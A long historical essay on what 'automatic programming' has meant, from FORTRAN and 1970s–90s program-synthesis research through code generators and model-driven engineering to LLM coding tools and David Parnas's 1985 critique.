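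Programmers who reject the comparison between LLMs and compilers usually start by arguing that nobody has to review a compiler's machine code before relying on it, whereas a programmer who puts an LLM's code into service has to be able to explain and fix it. Their complaint is about correctness, while the complaints Backus records are mostly about speed. Ryckman likewise recalls that before FORTRAN arrived, General Motors' "big unknown" was how much computer time it would take to translate and run the programs.

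Early users of FORTRAN also had plenty of trouble with correctness, so the contrast is less sharp than this makes it sound. Ryckman mentions "many translation errors", and says that people made a sport of reading the compiled programs, either to marvel at the translator or to "question its sanity". While testing the translator in 1956, its developers sometimes found a program so thoroughly rearranged that they assumed the translator had made a mistake, and only careful study showed that the program was right. After the release, users all over the country reported errors by telegram and phone, and the group spent until late summer of 1957 tracking them down. Backus and colleagues admitted in their 1957 paper that debugging the translator at the same time had "clouded" their experience of debugging FORTRAN programs.

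IBM had also promised too much. The group's preliminary report of November 1954 said that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called this "hopelessly optimistic" and blamed it for the weak error checking in the first version. One error message, "non-zero level reduction", meant that there was one parenthesis too many or too few.

People in the 1950s worried about more than speed. Backus may have remembered the speed complaints best, because speed was the problem his group had set out to solve. Few programmers had used a compiler like FORTRAN before 1957, so they had little chance to complain about its mistakes.

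Even so, a mistake by the FORTRAN translator was easier to deal with than most mistakes by an LLM. The 51-page manual defined what each statement meant, so a user could show that the translator had got something wrong. The group then sent correction cards to every installation, which fixed the error for everybody. No such manual defines what an English request means, so if an LLM writes a program that prints 5.0 when the user wanted 5, the LLM may not have broken any rule.

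The April 2026 blog post *Let's talk about LLMs* compares LLM coding to a different precedent, which the computer scientist Fred Brooks called automatic programming. In this kind of system, the machine starts from a statement of the problem and has to find the method itself. That leaves it much more to get wrong than a FORTRAN compiler, because a FORTRAN programmer had already chosen the method and written it as formulas and loops.

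Haldar hopes that programmers will learn from the 1950s and "not make the same mistakes". The skeptics of 1954 were largely right about the systems they had used, which were slow and often oversold, but they wrongly assumed that no later system could do better. FORTRAN's users could test that assumption by timing its programs against hand-written ones. Checking whether an LLM's program does what somebody wanted usually takes more work, and a good result on one request is weaker evidence about the next than it was with FORTRAN.

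## What did artificial intelligence researchers mean by it?

Artificial intelligence researchers mostly used "automatic programming" to mean getting a computer to work out how to do a task from a statement of what somebody wanted. With FORTRAN, the programmer still had to work that out. From the 1960s to the 1990s, researchers tried about half a dozen methods, which worked for small programs or narrow kinds of program.

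### From compilers to problem solving

Backus had linked automatic programming to artificial intelligence when the term still meant compilers. At the end of his 1958 paper *Automatic Programming*, he wrote that devising an efficient program for a complex task "may be taken to require thinking". He used "thinking" in a machine to mean only information processing that leads to behavior people would call thinking in a person. He expected research on machine thinking to improve automatic programming by letting users ask for programs more briefly and get more efficient ones. He also expected automatic programming to help that research, partly because programs that imitate thought tend to be very long. Two of his IBM colleagues were using FORTRAN to write a program that proved theorems in geometry, and he expected its 3,000 to 4,800 statements to become about 16,000 machine instructions.

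In 1945, Alan Turing had made a more limited prediction, that people would turn over to the machine any part of programming that was "quite mechanical" (quoted in Solar-Lezama's 2018 MIT course, *Introduction to Program Synthesis*). Backus was suggesting that machines might also take over some of the programming that was not mechanical.

By 1973, Robert Balzer of the University of Southern California already regarded the compiler meaning as history. In *A Global View of Automatic Programming*, Balzer (1973) complained that a loose definition would include text editors and operating systems as well as compilers. He wanted a system that accepted a problem stated in terms of a complete model of its domain, the subject the program is about. The system would solve the problem in those terms and then turn the solution into an efficient program. Someone who wanted a payroll program would describe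 employees and rates of pay without mentioning lists or arrays. Balzer saw most of the development of programming languages as a movement from specifying "HOW" to do something toward stating "WHAT" is desired.

Balzer's system would work in four phases:

1. In problem acquisition, it learns about the task and the domain from the user.
2. In process transformation, it turns the task into a sequence of steps, if the user has not already done so, and removes whatever the task does not need.
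3. In model verification, the user checks that this is the process they wanted.
4. In automatic coding, it chooses how to store the data and writes efficient code.

Hopper had used "automatic coding" for nearly the whole enterprise, but the term now meant only the last phase. Balzer still considered this the one essential phase, since a system without it would produce no programs. But even if this phase never made a mistake, people would still have to test and debug, because the system could misunderstand the user in an earlier phase.

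Balzer also described a more gradual route that Alan Perlis had suggested. It would start from FORTRAN and replace some of the programmer's instructions with declarations, and the system would prompt the programmer for details about them. A programmer who declared an array, for example, might be prompted to specify whether its size would change while the program ran. Balzer thought this would be useful to existing programmers but doubted how far the approach could be extended.

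### Programs from proofs

In deductive synthesis, a person writes the specification in logic, and the system proves that a suitable answer exists for every permitted input. *Fundamentals of Deductive Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1992) explains that the proof must be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find the answer. The system can then extract a program from the proof.

Take the task of finding the larger of two numbers. The specification says that for any numbers *a* and *b* there is a number *z* such that

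```
z ≥ a,  z ≥ b,  and (z = a or z = b)
```

This defines the maximum without giving a method for finding it. The proof has two cases.

1. Suppose *a* ≥ *b*. Let *z* be *a*. Then *z* ≥ *a* because they are equal, *z* ≥ *b* by assumption, and *z* is one of the two numbers.
2. Suppose instead that *a* < *b*. Let *z* be *b*. Then *z* ≥ *b* because they are equal, *z* ≥ *a* by assumption, and *z* is again one of the two numbers.

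One of the cases must hold, and each of them supplies a value for *z*. The program consists of the test that separates the cases and the two values:

```
if a ≥ b then a else b
```

A proof by contradiction might show that a maximum exists without producing one, so it would not give a program. A program that repeats a step needs a proof by mathematical induction, in which, for example, the result for a list of one length leads to the result for the next length. The early theorem provers handled induction badly, so they had trouble producing loops.

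A program obtained in this way is certain to meet its specification, but finding the proof is hard. Many rules of inference can apply at each step, so the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, a proposal from the research institute SRI, called the results of early work "understandably meager" and suggested that theorem proving might be the wrong approach to some programming tasks. In *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, Rich and Waters (1992) wrote that the methods still could not handle programs of realistic size. A user could guide the proof, but they doubted that people who wanted to avoid programming would want to prove theorems instead. They also noted that a theorem prover does not favor efficient programs. If a proof that the maximum exists included unnecessary cases, the resulting program would still be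 correct but would make unnecessary tests.

### Refining a specification by rules

Transformational systems rewrite the specification step by step until it becomes a program. According to Rich and Waters, this approach dominated research on automatic programming. Each transformation has a pattern to look for, conditions that must hold, and a replacement. Most transformations preserve correctness.

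Suppose that a program must find out whether *x* belongs to the set *S*. The user writes

```
found := x in S
```

One rule replaces membership with its definition:

```
found := (some e in S has e = x)
```

If a list *L* holds exactly the members of *S*, another rule can turn "some" into a loop over the list:

```
found := false
for each e in L:
    if e = x then found := true
```

This works, but it carries on to the end of the list even after finding *x*. Nothing in the loop can set `found` back to false, so a further rule lets it stop at the first match:

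```
found := false
for each e in L:
    if e = x then
        found := true
        leave the loop
```

Rich and Waters call a rule "vertical" if it replaces something like a specification with ordinary code, as the rule that introduced the loop did. A "horizontal" rule, such as the one that stopped the loop early, improves or rearranges the program without changing its level of abstraction.

Choosing which rule to apply next is much harder than applying it. If the list were long and in alphabetical order, a program could search it far more quickly by looking in the middle, discarding half and repeating. A system that had already settled on checking the items one by one might never find this method. In Rich and Waters's own, longer example, a program that converts octal numbers, moving one calculation out of a loop too early would have blocked a better improvement later. Designers therefore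 had to restrict the rules or let the system ask a person for advice. Compilers came to use restricted sets of rules, but systems that took advice were still used only in laboratories in 1992.

The line between rewriting and proving was not sharp. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) describes DEDALUS, a running system that used deductive techniques but worked by transforming specifications. Many of its rules expressed facts about numbers, lists and sets.

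Other researchers tried to write down what a skilled programmer knows. *A Summary of the PSI Program Synthesis System*, from 1977, describes a system of cooperating "experts". One interpreted the user's English, and another built a model of the program. The coding expert, David Barstow's PECOS, had about 400 rules on matters such as how to store a collection of items. A set, for example, could be stored as a list or as a table with a yes-or-no entry for every possible member. With the table, a program can test membership in one step, but the table may take up far more space. PSI had a separate efficiency expert to help with such choices.

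PSI produced simple programs for handling symbols, in the languages LISP or SAIL. Two years later, Green showed a sample dialogue with the system in *Results in Knowledge-Based Program Synthesis* and reported that it produced efficient programs from several kinds of specification. But people had to write every rule by hand, and rules about programming were not enough. After studying software that interprets measurements from oil wells, Barstow concluded in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* that knowledge of a program's subject matter seemed at least as important as deduction or knowledge of programming.

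### Examples, conversation and random variation

It is easier to give examples of what a program should do than to describe it in logic, but the system then has to guess more. Solar-Lezama distinguishes programming by example, where the user gives only inputs and outputs, from programming by demonstration, where the user also shows the steps between them. If a user gives only the input 6 and the output 720, the program might compute a factorial or multiply by 120. If the user also shows the steps 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, the factorial is much more likely.

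Rich and Waters concluded that programming by example was "of only theoretical interest" except as a supplement to other specifications or in a narrow domain, because the problem of generalizing from examples quickly became unmanageable. The 2013 version of Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel used programming by example in one such domain with a feature called FlashFill. It takes a few examples of how the user wants to rearrange some data, works out a small program, and applies it to the remaining rows. Solar-Lezama calls this the first commercial application of program synthesis.

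The main aim of many researchers in the 1970s was a computer that people could program by conversing with it. Patricia Goldberg of IBM began a paper called *Automatic Programming* by describing the field's problem as making the computer "more accessible to the non-programmer". Heidorn's 1976 survey, *Automatic Programming Through Natural Language Dialogue*, compared four projects to build systems that would discuss a user's requirements in natural language and then write the program. Heidorn regarded such a system as the ultimate objective of the field. *English as a very high level language for simulation programming* described a system that took a simple queuing problem stated in English and produced a program to simulate the queue. It also produced an English description of the problem for the user to check.

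Heidorn's system handled one kind of problem, whereas Balzer's group wanted theirs to learn any subject by talking to the user. In *Domain-Independent Automatic Programming*, Balzer, Greenfeld and colleagues (1974) hoped that a client would eventually negotiate with a computer in much the same terms as with a programmer. The system would guide the conversation with partly completed forms and build a Loose Model of the problem, which could be incomplete or ambiguous. It would try to turn this into a Precise Model that a computer could execute. If it failed, it would work out what was missing and ask the user. The group had only just begun to build the system when they described this plan.

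Balzer had written in 1973 that natural-language understanding was already good enough and should not be a bottleneck. This was too optimistic. According to Flener's *Achievements and Prospects of Program Synthesis*, Balzer's SAFE project tried hard to start from informal specifications but eventually switched to defining a formal language, Gist. Nobody had built a complete compiler for Gist by 1992. Balzer's *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1985) still included acquiring and checking the specification in the "extended" problem, and reported failures as well as successes. The group had a working testbed, which it used to build its own prototypes and planned to release to other researchers. The testbed was useful but fell well short of a computer that could take a programmer's place in a negotiation.

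Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs and runs them on test cases. It keeps the better ones, makes random changes to them, swaps parts between them, and repeats the process. It needs neither proofs nor rules about good programming. *Open issues in genetic programming* (O'Neill, Vanneschi and colleagues, 2010) dates the first experiments to around 1960 and John Koza's naming and popularization of the method to around 1990.

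To find the maximum of two numbers, the tests might require 5 from the inputs 3 and 5, 7 from 7 and 2, and 4 from 4 and 4. A program that always returns *a* passes two of these tests, and so does one that always returns *b*. Combining and changing such programs might eventually produce the program from the proof above. But it might also produce this one:

```
if a > 6 then a else b
```

This passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for 5 and 3. More tests would catch this mistake, but no finite number can cover every pair of numbers. The method has done well on benchmark problems where the output depends on the input in a simple way, and less well where a program needs loops or has to solve several smaller problems first. If the score depends only on the final output, a program that solves one of the smaller problems may get no credit for it.

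### Assistants for programmers

Some of the same researchers gave up on full automation and designed systems to help programmers. Balzer and Charles Rich of MIT helped write a 1983 report for the US Air Force that proposed a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant.

*Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (Green, Luckham and colleagues, 1983) started from the difficulty of changing old software. When programmers optimize code, they spread information through the program and create dependencies between its parts. Often nobody has kept the specification or recorded the reasons for the programmers' choices, so maintainers have to work on the optimized code. The report proposed that maintainers change the specification instead and let the machine derive the code again.

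Suppose a program searches many lists of names, and its users now want it to ignore capital letters. Under existing practice, a programmer would have to find and change every optimized search. Under the proposal, the programmer would change the specification's definition of when two names match, and the assistant would replay the earlier transformations, adjusting them where necessary. The assistant could do this because it would have recorded every decision and the reason for it. Users could also run the specification as a prototype and find their mistakes before anyone had written the efficient version.

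The report called this arrangement "machine-in-the-loop". It was intended for military programs of more than a million instructions, which then occupied over a hundred programmers for several years. Green and colleagues planned to start with separate tools for jobs such as testing and project management, and to combine them later. Nine years later, Rich and Waters wrote that academic research on automatic programming had not yet had much effect on commercial systems. Maintaining a program today still mostly means editing its source code, even when a coding agent does the editing.

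Rich and his colleague Richard Waters had a smaller version of the idea working in their project, the Programmer's Apprentice. They had observed that experienced programmers usually think in familiar combinations of instructions rather than single ones. They called these combinations clichés. One example is going through a file and printing a report on each item. A cliché has a fixed structure, gaps to fill in, and constraints on what may fill them.

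KBEmacs, a prototype from the project, added commands for using clichés to an ordinary text editor. In one demonstration, the programmer gave five commands, which requested a simple report, specified which repair records to cover, set the prompt for a unit's identifying key, set the title, and finally removed the summary from the end. KBEmacs produced 55 lines of Ada code. The commands could be short because the library already contained a general report, including the code for page breaks and headings. Programmers could also edit the text by hand, and KBEmacs would work out the structure again.

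Another prototype, the Requirements Apprentice, looked for problems before anyone wrote code. In a demonstration based on a university library, an analyst defined one operation for removing a book from the records and another for removing all books with a given ISBN, the number that identifies a published title. The analyst had also said that an ISBN uniquely identifies a book. The system deduced from this that the two operations were the same and reported a conflict. The analyst then realized they had used "book" to mean both a title and a single copy of it.

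This is good evidence that a machine can find a real mistake in a requirement, though the demonstration was prepared. Rich and Waters admitted that the system's full explanation of the conflict was too long to be useful, and that even the list of premises had over twenty entries. Clichés help only with the routine parts of a problem, so a complete system would also have needed deduction and transformation for the rest.

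### Three features that did not go together

In 1992 Rich and Waters tried to explain why the wider goal had proved so difficult, developing an argument from their 1988 article *Automatic Programming*. They began with a "cocktail party" description of automatic programming as people imagined it. An end user who knows only the application writes a brief requirement, a system with knowledge only of programming produces an efficient program, and programming is no longer needed. Such a system would be end-user oriented, dealing directly with the people who want the program; general-purpose, working as well in one field as in another; and fully automatic, needing no human assistance.

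They thought this description rested on six myths. One was that the system could do without knowledge of the user's field. A brief request works only if the listener knows enough to fill in what it leaves out. For example, when a company wants new accounting software, a manager's vague request goes to an accounting expert, then to an analyst who knows both accounting and programming, and then to a programmer. Someone who knows nothing about programming never has to deal with someone who knows nothing about accounting.

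Rich and Waters concluded that a system with all three features was also a myth, because it would have to be an expert in every field. They saw "no hint" that artificial intelligence was near this. They also rejected the idea that requirements can be complete, and with it the idea that programming runs in one direction from requirement to program. Users begin with a vague idea, change their minds, and want advice, such as that relaxing a requirement slightly would allow a much faster program. An automatic system would therefore have to hold a dialogue with users and explain its assumptions.

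The remaining myths were about the end of programming. Rich and Waters expected people would still have to write, debug and maintain whatever they gave the new systems, as users of complex spreadsheets already did. They also expected large projects to continue, because people would use any gain in productivity to attempt applications that were "enormous rather than merely huge". They compared future systems to vacuum cleaners, which save a lot of labor but still leave some, rather than to self-cleaning ovens.

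In their view, every practical approach lacked one of the three features. The bottom-up approach was meant for programmers rather than end users, and provided higher-level languages, as FORTRAN had done. The narrow-domain approach was not general, but its database query systems let people produce reports without a programmer. The assistant approach, which included the Programmer's Apprentice, was not fully automatic.

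LLM systems have gone a long way toward being general-purpose. In 2026 a person can ask the same coding agent for a payroll program, a game or a database query, and nobody has to write rules for each field first. Training on a vast range of text has given LLMs much of the knowledge that Rich and Waters thought no system could combine. It does not supply all the knowledge a program needs, because an accounting program, for example, may depend on a company's own unwritten practices.

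These systems are also open to end users in that anyone can ask in English for a program, which was far beyond artificial intelligence in 1992. It is less clear whether people who cannot program can tell when the result is wrong or keep a larger program working. The 2026 Hacker News discussion described earlier does not settle this, because most participants knew how to program.

Whether programming can be fully automated depends on the size of the task. One request can be enough for a small program like the one that adds two numbers, so an LLM can offer all three features at once for such programs. In the larger project dugmartin described in that discussion, the coding was close to automatic, but deciding what to build was not, and the specification took far longer than the coding. This fits Rich and Waters's prediction that people would still have to craft the input carefully, though it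 is one person's way of working, and others may specify less and accept more of the agent's choices.

### Why many researchers preferred "program synthesis"

The names "automatic programming" and "program synthesis" overlapped for a long time. The designers of PSI called it a "program synthesis system" in 1977 and listed "automatic programming" among the keywords. Flener treats the names as synonyms but almost always uses "program synthesis", which Solar-Lezama also prefers in his course. Neither explains the preference, though their accounts suggest likely reasons.

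The term "automatic programming" had changed meaning over time and was associated with large promises. Flener remarks that people often dismissed the hope of synthesizing programs as a dream, and the older term made this reaction more likely because it seemed to mean programming without people. Flener's definition of synthesis allows "as much or as little interaction as the specifier wants", so a system that requires user input still qualifies.

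The newer name, program synthesis, also made it easier to separate the research from compiling. Solar-Lezama says a traditional compiler applies its rules on a fixed schedule, whereas a synthesizer normally searches for a program that meets the requirements. A compiler given `if a ≥ b then a else b` only has to translate it, but a synthesizer given the three conditions on *z* has to find the test `a ≥ b`. Solar-Lezama admits the line is blurry, because some compilers search for the fastest version of a program. He also counts LLM tools such as GitHub Copilot as program synthesis.

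"Synthesis" also suited a wider range of work. Researchers have used synthesis techniques to give students feedback on programming assignments and to find readable rules in data. Solar-Lezama describes such uses as problems that "seemingly have nothing to do with automatic programming". In genetic programming, however, researchers kept "automatic programming" as the name of a goal.

Flener doubts that there is a lasting difference between synthesis and compiling. Flener argues that a specification formal enough for a machine to turn into a program is already a program in an unfamiliar language, and that the real programming took place when somebody wrote the specification. Flener adapts a well-known remark about artificial intelligence to conclude that program synthesis deals with "whatever has not been compiled yet".

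## How do code generators work, and what do they guarantee?

Code generators only combine a person's description with ready-made code, so they avoid the search that made program synthesis hard. The same description produces the same code every time, but that doesn't guarantee that the code is correct or that the description fits what anybody needs.

### The tools and their names

Generators, such as Holberton's, which produced sorting programs, are about as old as compilers. Mildred Koss, another early UNIVAC programmer, later described generators, interpreters, assemblers and compilers as "automatic programming".

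Report generators brought code generation to ordinary offices. To list customers by city, with the total each city owed, a user gave the generator the file's name, the sort order and the column to add up. The generator wrote the code to read the file, start new pages and keep the totals. Application generators produced larger business programs, some of them in COBOL, and let programmers insert or override parts of the code. Fourth-generation languages, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, offered short commands for the same kinds of work, usually working with a database. Rich and Waters also mention "screen painters", which let the user draw the layout of a data-entry screen and then generated the code to run the terminal and reach the database.

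Programmers had generators of their own. A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of its input, and yacc, which Johnson, in *Yacc*, calls a "compiler-compiler", generates parsers from grammars. This rule describes dates such as "July 4, 1776":

```
date : month_name day ',' year ;
```

Yacc turns a set of such rules into a parser in the language C. To accept 7/4/1776 as well, the programmer adds a rule and runs yacc again:

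```
date : month '/' day '/' year ;
```

The parser is a machine with numbered states and a stack that records what it has read so far. The two rules are much easier to read than the parser, which few people would want to edit by hand.

In 2001 the Object Management Group, an industry standards body, published its "model-driven architecture", in which developers would draw precise models of a system, typically as Unified Modeling Language (UML) diagrams, and tools would turn the models into code. People now use "model-driven engineering" for the wider practice of building software around such models. At about the same time, in *Components and Generative Programming*, Czarnecki and Eisenecker (1999) proposed the "automatic selection and assembly of components on demand". Their 2000 book on generative programming applied this to families of similar systems. *A Catalog of Patterns for Program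 Generation* (Voelter, 2004) gives the example of a family of stacks. A programmer chooses the type of item, whether the stack should keep count of its size, and whether several parts of a program may use it at once, and the generator assembles a stack to match. Low-code tools let people make similar choices on graphical screens.

Most of these makers did not call their work automatic programming. They preferred names that described the input or the method, as compiler writers had done. In *Optimizing the Performance of a Relational Algebra Database Interface*, however, Smith and Chang (1975) wrote that their system used "automatic programming techniques". The user stated which data they wanted, and the system searched for an efficient way to retrieve it. This search was closer to the artificial intelligence research of the time than to filling in a template. More often, other people applied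 the term. Rich and Waters counted program generators as the narrow-domain kind of automatic programming, and Lyu and colleagues later classified low-code platforms in much the same way.

### One customer record, generated twice

Suppose a shop keeps a name and an email address for each customer. A programmer writes this model:

```
record Customer
  name:  text
  email: text
```

The shop's generator has a template for database tables. It copies the plain text as it stands and replaces the parts in braces:

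```
CREATE TABLE {record} (
  id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY{for each field},
  {field} {database type}{end}
);
```

The generator puts `Customer` in place of `{record}`. It then repeats everything between `{for each field}` and `{end}` once for each field in the model, and looks up the type in a short list, where `text` becomes `TEXT` for the database. The result is

```
CREATE TABLE Customer (
  id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
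  name TEXT,
  email TEXT
);
```

From the same model, another template produces a class, which is the form the record takes inside a Python program:

```
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass
class Customer:
    name: str
    email: str
```

Real generators save more typing than this. In Voelter's example, a record holds a person's name and age, and the generator turns each field into a Java variable and two methods, one to read the variable and one to change it.

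Now the shop wants to store telephone numbers. The programmer adds `phone: text` to the model and runs the generator again. The table gains the line `phone TEXT` and the class gains `phone: str`. The only other change is a comma after `email TEXT`. Because the generator writes both files, the programmer can't update one and forget the other, a common mistake when people maintain both by hand.

However, the shop's existing database already contains a table called `Customer`, so the new `CREATE TABLE` command will fail. Somebody has to write a command that adds a column to the old table, or extend the generator to compare the two versions of the model and write that command.

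### What happens to edits made by hand

Suppose that before the telephone numbers came up, a colleague had opened the generated class and added a method for starting letters:

```
    def greeting(self):
        return "Dear " + self.name
```

The generator has no record of this method, so when it runs again, it overwrites the file and the method disappears. The program that prints the shop's letters stops with an error, perhaps days later, and the person who added the telephone field may not know why.

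The simplest remedy is a protected area. The template puts two marker comments in the class, and the generator copies the code between them into the new version. This works until somebody renames or removes the part of the model that the area belonged to, which leaves the generator with nowhere to put the code.

A safer remedy is to keep the handwritten code in a file that the generator never touches. In an object-oriented language the colleague can write a subclass, which has everything the generated class has and adds to it:

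```
class ShopCustomer(Customer):
    def greeting(self):
        return "Dear " + self.name
```

The rest of the program must then create a `ShopCustomer` wherever it used to create a `Customer`. Voelter suggests giving this job to a "factory", a single routine that creates all such objects.

Subclasses can also let developers extend generated code while preventing them from leaving out its checks. In Voelter's example of a bank account, the generated deposit method checks that the amount is positive, calls a method that the developer must write in a subclass to carry out the deposit, and then checks the new balance.

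Yacc instead keeps the handwritten code in the input. Next to each grammar rule, the programmer can write C code for the parser to run when it recognizes that rule, and yacc copies this code into the parser each time it generates the parser. Similarly, a shop that wanted greetings for suppliers and staff as well as customers could put the greeting method in the template.

All these remedies follow the rule that programmers edit the model and leave the generated code alone. They can even delete the code without losing anything, because the generator will reproduce it exactly if they keep the model and the same version of the generator and its templates. If each run rearranged the whole class, somebody would have to check all of it again after every small change to the model. (Some programmers now try to keep and edit an English specification instead of the code.) Voelter thinks programmers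 should rarely need even to read generated code. Voelter agrees with the common complaint that such code is typically hard to read and modify, but says there are better ways to combine it with handwritten code than modifying it.

The line between model and code is partly a matter of habit. Voelter defines a model as something a tool must transform into something more concrete before a computer can execute it, and admits that Java source could count as a low-level model by this definition. Programmers already treat compiled code the way Voelter wants them to treat generated code.

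### What a generator does not guarantee

A generator guarantees that its output follows from the model and the templates. If either is wrong, the output will be wrong too, but just as consistent.

A mistake in a template spreads widely. If the shop's list of types turned `text` into a database column of at most 20 characters, longer names and email addresses would not fit in any table. But correcting the list and running the generator again would repair all the tables at once, whereas mistakes in handwritten code have to be found one by one.

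A mistake in the model is harder to catch, because the generator has nothing to compare the model with. The shop's model allows one email address per customer. If many customers have two, the generated table will match the model but have no place for the second address. A slip in Voelter's catalog shows how small such a mistake can be. The model of the bank account requires the balance after a deposit to be *greater* than the old balance plus the amount. A generator that copied this rule would produce a check that rejected every correct deposit. The Java code beside the model tests for equality instead, which is presumably what Voelter meant.

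Generators can catch some mistakes by checking the model against a metamodel, a set of rules about what models may contain. One of Voelter's examples stops with an error if a configuration setting's type is not text. Yacc fails to produce a parser from rules that contradict each other, and Johnson reports that some users found errors in their designs by trying to write a valid grammar. But these checks only show that a model is well formed.

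This matters most when someone outside the project has to approve the software. *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* (Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield, 2014) describes a case in which the cost of certifying code for government information systems increased eightfold because the code from commercial generators was inefficient and hard to read. In aviation, developers can instead qualify the generator itself. Without an arrangement like that, people still have to read generated code, even if they follow the rule against editing it.

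### Why generators spread in narrow domains

Whittle and colleagues wanted to know why some companies had great success with model-driven engineering while others failed badly. They surveyed 450 practitioners online and interviewed 22 more, most with long experience of the approach, from 17 companies in nine industrial sectors. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. *Empirical assessment of MDE in industry*, an earlier paper by Hutchinson, Whittle and colleagues, describes the research as largely qualitative and advises readers to interpret its lessons with care.

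The companies that succeeded had mostly built small languages for narrow subjects they understood well, such as one family of printers, instead of modeling everything in UML. Some developed a language and its generator in as little as two weeks. The companies seldom generated whole systems. At one, developers generated the simple parts and left the complex ones to experienced programmers. Successful projects also tended to start with small teams that noticed they kept writing similar code, while those imposed by senior managers usually struggled.

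Most companies seemed to gain between 20 and 30 per cent in productivity. Whittle and colleagues argue that this gain alone does not justify the change, because training and reorganization can easily cost as much. One company had to retrain hundreds of programmers, many of whom could not get used to working with abstract models. The interviewees valued other benefits more, above all having to describe the structure of their software explicitly.

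This pattern arises largely because a generator must be used many times before it saves time overall. If a generator takes two weeks to build and saves half a day on each screen, it takes about twenty screens to recover the time spent building it. A company that makes printers or sells car loans may need hundreds of similar screens, but a consultancy that builds something different for each client may never need twenty. One large consultancy told the researchers that it had often used the approach successfully with clients in specific fields but thought it too unlikely to work in-house. Voelter likewise says that building a generator for a one-off product usually isn't worth the work.

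Rich and Waters observed that widening a generator's scope gets harder with each added feature, though the first few are seldom difficult. They also considered combining several special-purpose languages an unsolved problem, and more than twenty years later Whittle and colleagues still called it a challenge.

The study is better evidence about how companies use model-driven engineering than about how many do. Whittle and colleagues say their data refute the claim that only specialists in niche markets use it. The respondents came from many industries, but the researchers had asked for people with experience of the approach and advertised partly on the Object Management Group's website. Most of the interviewees were positive about it, so the study probably understates the failures. A follow-up, *Comparing and contrasting model-driven engineering at three large companies* (Burden, Heldal and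 Whittle, 2014), calls the earlier results useful but the study very broad.

### Generators and LLMs together

Much of the difficulty of using a generator is in learning its notation and writing good models. In *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?*, Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck (2026) say they believe this difficulty is why model-driven engineering declined after the early 2010s. LLMs could make both tasks easier, and researchers have tried combining them with generators in several ways.

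BMW's financial services business uses its own small language to describe loans and other products in each regional market, and an existing generator turns the descriptions into Java and TypeScript. Chand and Kuntz (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation*, trained two small LLMs, of about 7 billion parameters each, to write these descriptions, using 774 examples of English instructions and the resulting changes. The better one produced exactly the expected files in 66 per cent of 105 test cases. Developers who used the language daily rated a sample of 20 outputs highly, but two of the 20 failed when run through the generator, one of them because the LLM had made up a data type. Each failure needed only a one-line correction. The developers expected to save 40 per cent or more of their time on small markets, but one expected to save only 5 to 10 per cent on large ones.

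The generator helped check the LLM's work here, but it could catch only some kinds of mistake. If an LLM gave the shop's telephone field the type "whole number", the generator would accept the model, and the database would drop the leading zero from a phone number. Checking also gets harder as the number of models grows. *From Text to DSL* (2026) describes projects with separate models for the data and the screens, each of which must obey its own metamodel and refer correctly to the other.

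The work can also run in the opposite order. In *A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), templates produce the first version of the Java code, with a written description of each unfinished method, and an LLM then fills in the methods. For the shop, the template would supply the `Customer` class and an empty `greeting` method, and the LLM would write the one line inside it. On 20 tasks with five LLMs, code produced this way passed the tests more often than code the LLMs wrote alone. Templates reliably produce the code that is always the same, so the LLM only has to write the code that differs each time, which templates can't produce.

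Calamo and colleagues went further and let LLM agents rewrite a generator's output, which breaks the rule against editing it. They took eight student exercises, each with a tested UML model, and used a template-based generator to turn each model into a Java program. These programs always pass the tests that the same toolset derives from the model, but they look dated and contain no business rules beyond those in the model. The agents had to rebuild them with modern web technology. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a strong LLM in early 2026, the new programs passed 821 of 825 tests, though three of the eight failed at least one. Each program took about 73 minutes and cost about $15 on average.

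When a cheaper LLM, Kimi K2.5, did most of the work, the new programs passed only 66 per cent of their tests. The pass rate rose to 96 per cent when the researchers gave the agents the model from which the code had been generated, instead of the code itself. They suggest that the model sets out clearly what the tests check, while in the generated code this is hard to find among thousands of other lines. The comparison is rough, since an LLM also adapted the tests to each new program and the number of tests varied between runs. Still, it supports generator users' habit of treating the model, rather than the generated code, as the main document.

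A team could also have an LLM write the generator itself. The shop's programmer might ask for a template that produces a web form from each record, read it carefully, try it on a few models, and then run it without the LLM. Any mistake in the template would appear in every form, but the programmer would have only one short text to check, however many forms the shop needed. This makes most sense for large amounts of similar code, where generators have always done well. For a single form, the programmer might as well ask the LLM to write it directly.

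## Has the term always meant programming in a higher-level language?

David Parnas claimed that "automatic programming" has always meant programming in a higher-level language. That description fits the systems of the 1950s well, but not all the artificial intelligence research that followed. It partly fits programming with LLMs. Users still have to specify whatever they care about, as programmers do in any language, but they can often get a reasonably fast program without specifying the method, which Parnas did not expect.

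### Parnas's argument

Parnas made the claim in a dispute about missile defense. In March 1983 President Reagan had called for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon office in charge of the project later convened a panel on the computing it would need. Parnas resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his resignation letter on why nobody would be able to trust the software. He argued that it would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody knew in advance, that it could not be tested under realistic conditions, and that a battle would be over too soon for programmers to fix anything.

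Parnas devoted one essay to automatic programming because he had heard people call it the solution to the software problem throughout his career. He wrote that people had used the phrase for Gorn's assembler and later for languages such as IT, FORTRAN and ALGOL. Each time, the programmer entered a specification and the computer produced machine code. He concluded that the phrase had only ever been "a euphemism" for using a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

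He then argued that if a specification describes an algorithm, writing it "is really writing a program", and little has changed. Otherwise, he said, the computer has to find the algorithm itself, and the resulting program is usually "woefully inefficient".

For example, an instruction to put a list of names in alphabetical order describes a result but not a method. A computer could follow it by trying every possible order until it reached an alphabetical one, but ten names have 3,628,800 possible orders. Somebody who wanted a faster program would have to do some programming, by describing a faster way to sort.

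Parnas's argument was narrower than the famous sentence suggests. He wrote "usually", and he doubted that specifications without algorithms would prove practical for systems with limited computing capacity and strict deadlines. He also objected, for reasons unrelated to speed, that people made mistakes in such specifications just as they did in algorithms, and that nobody had the information to write a specification they could trust for missile defense.

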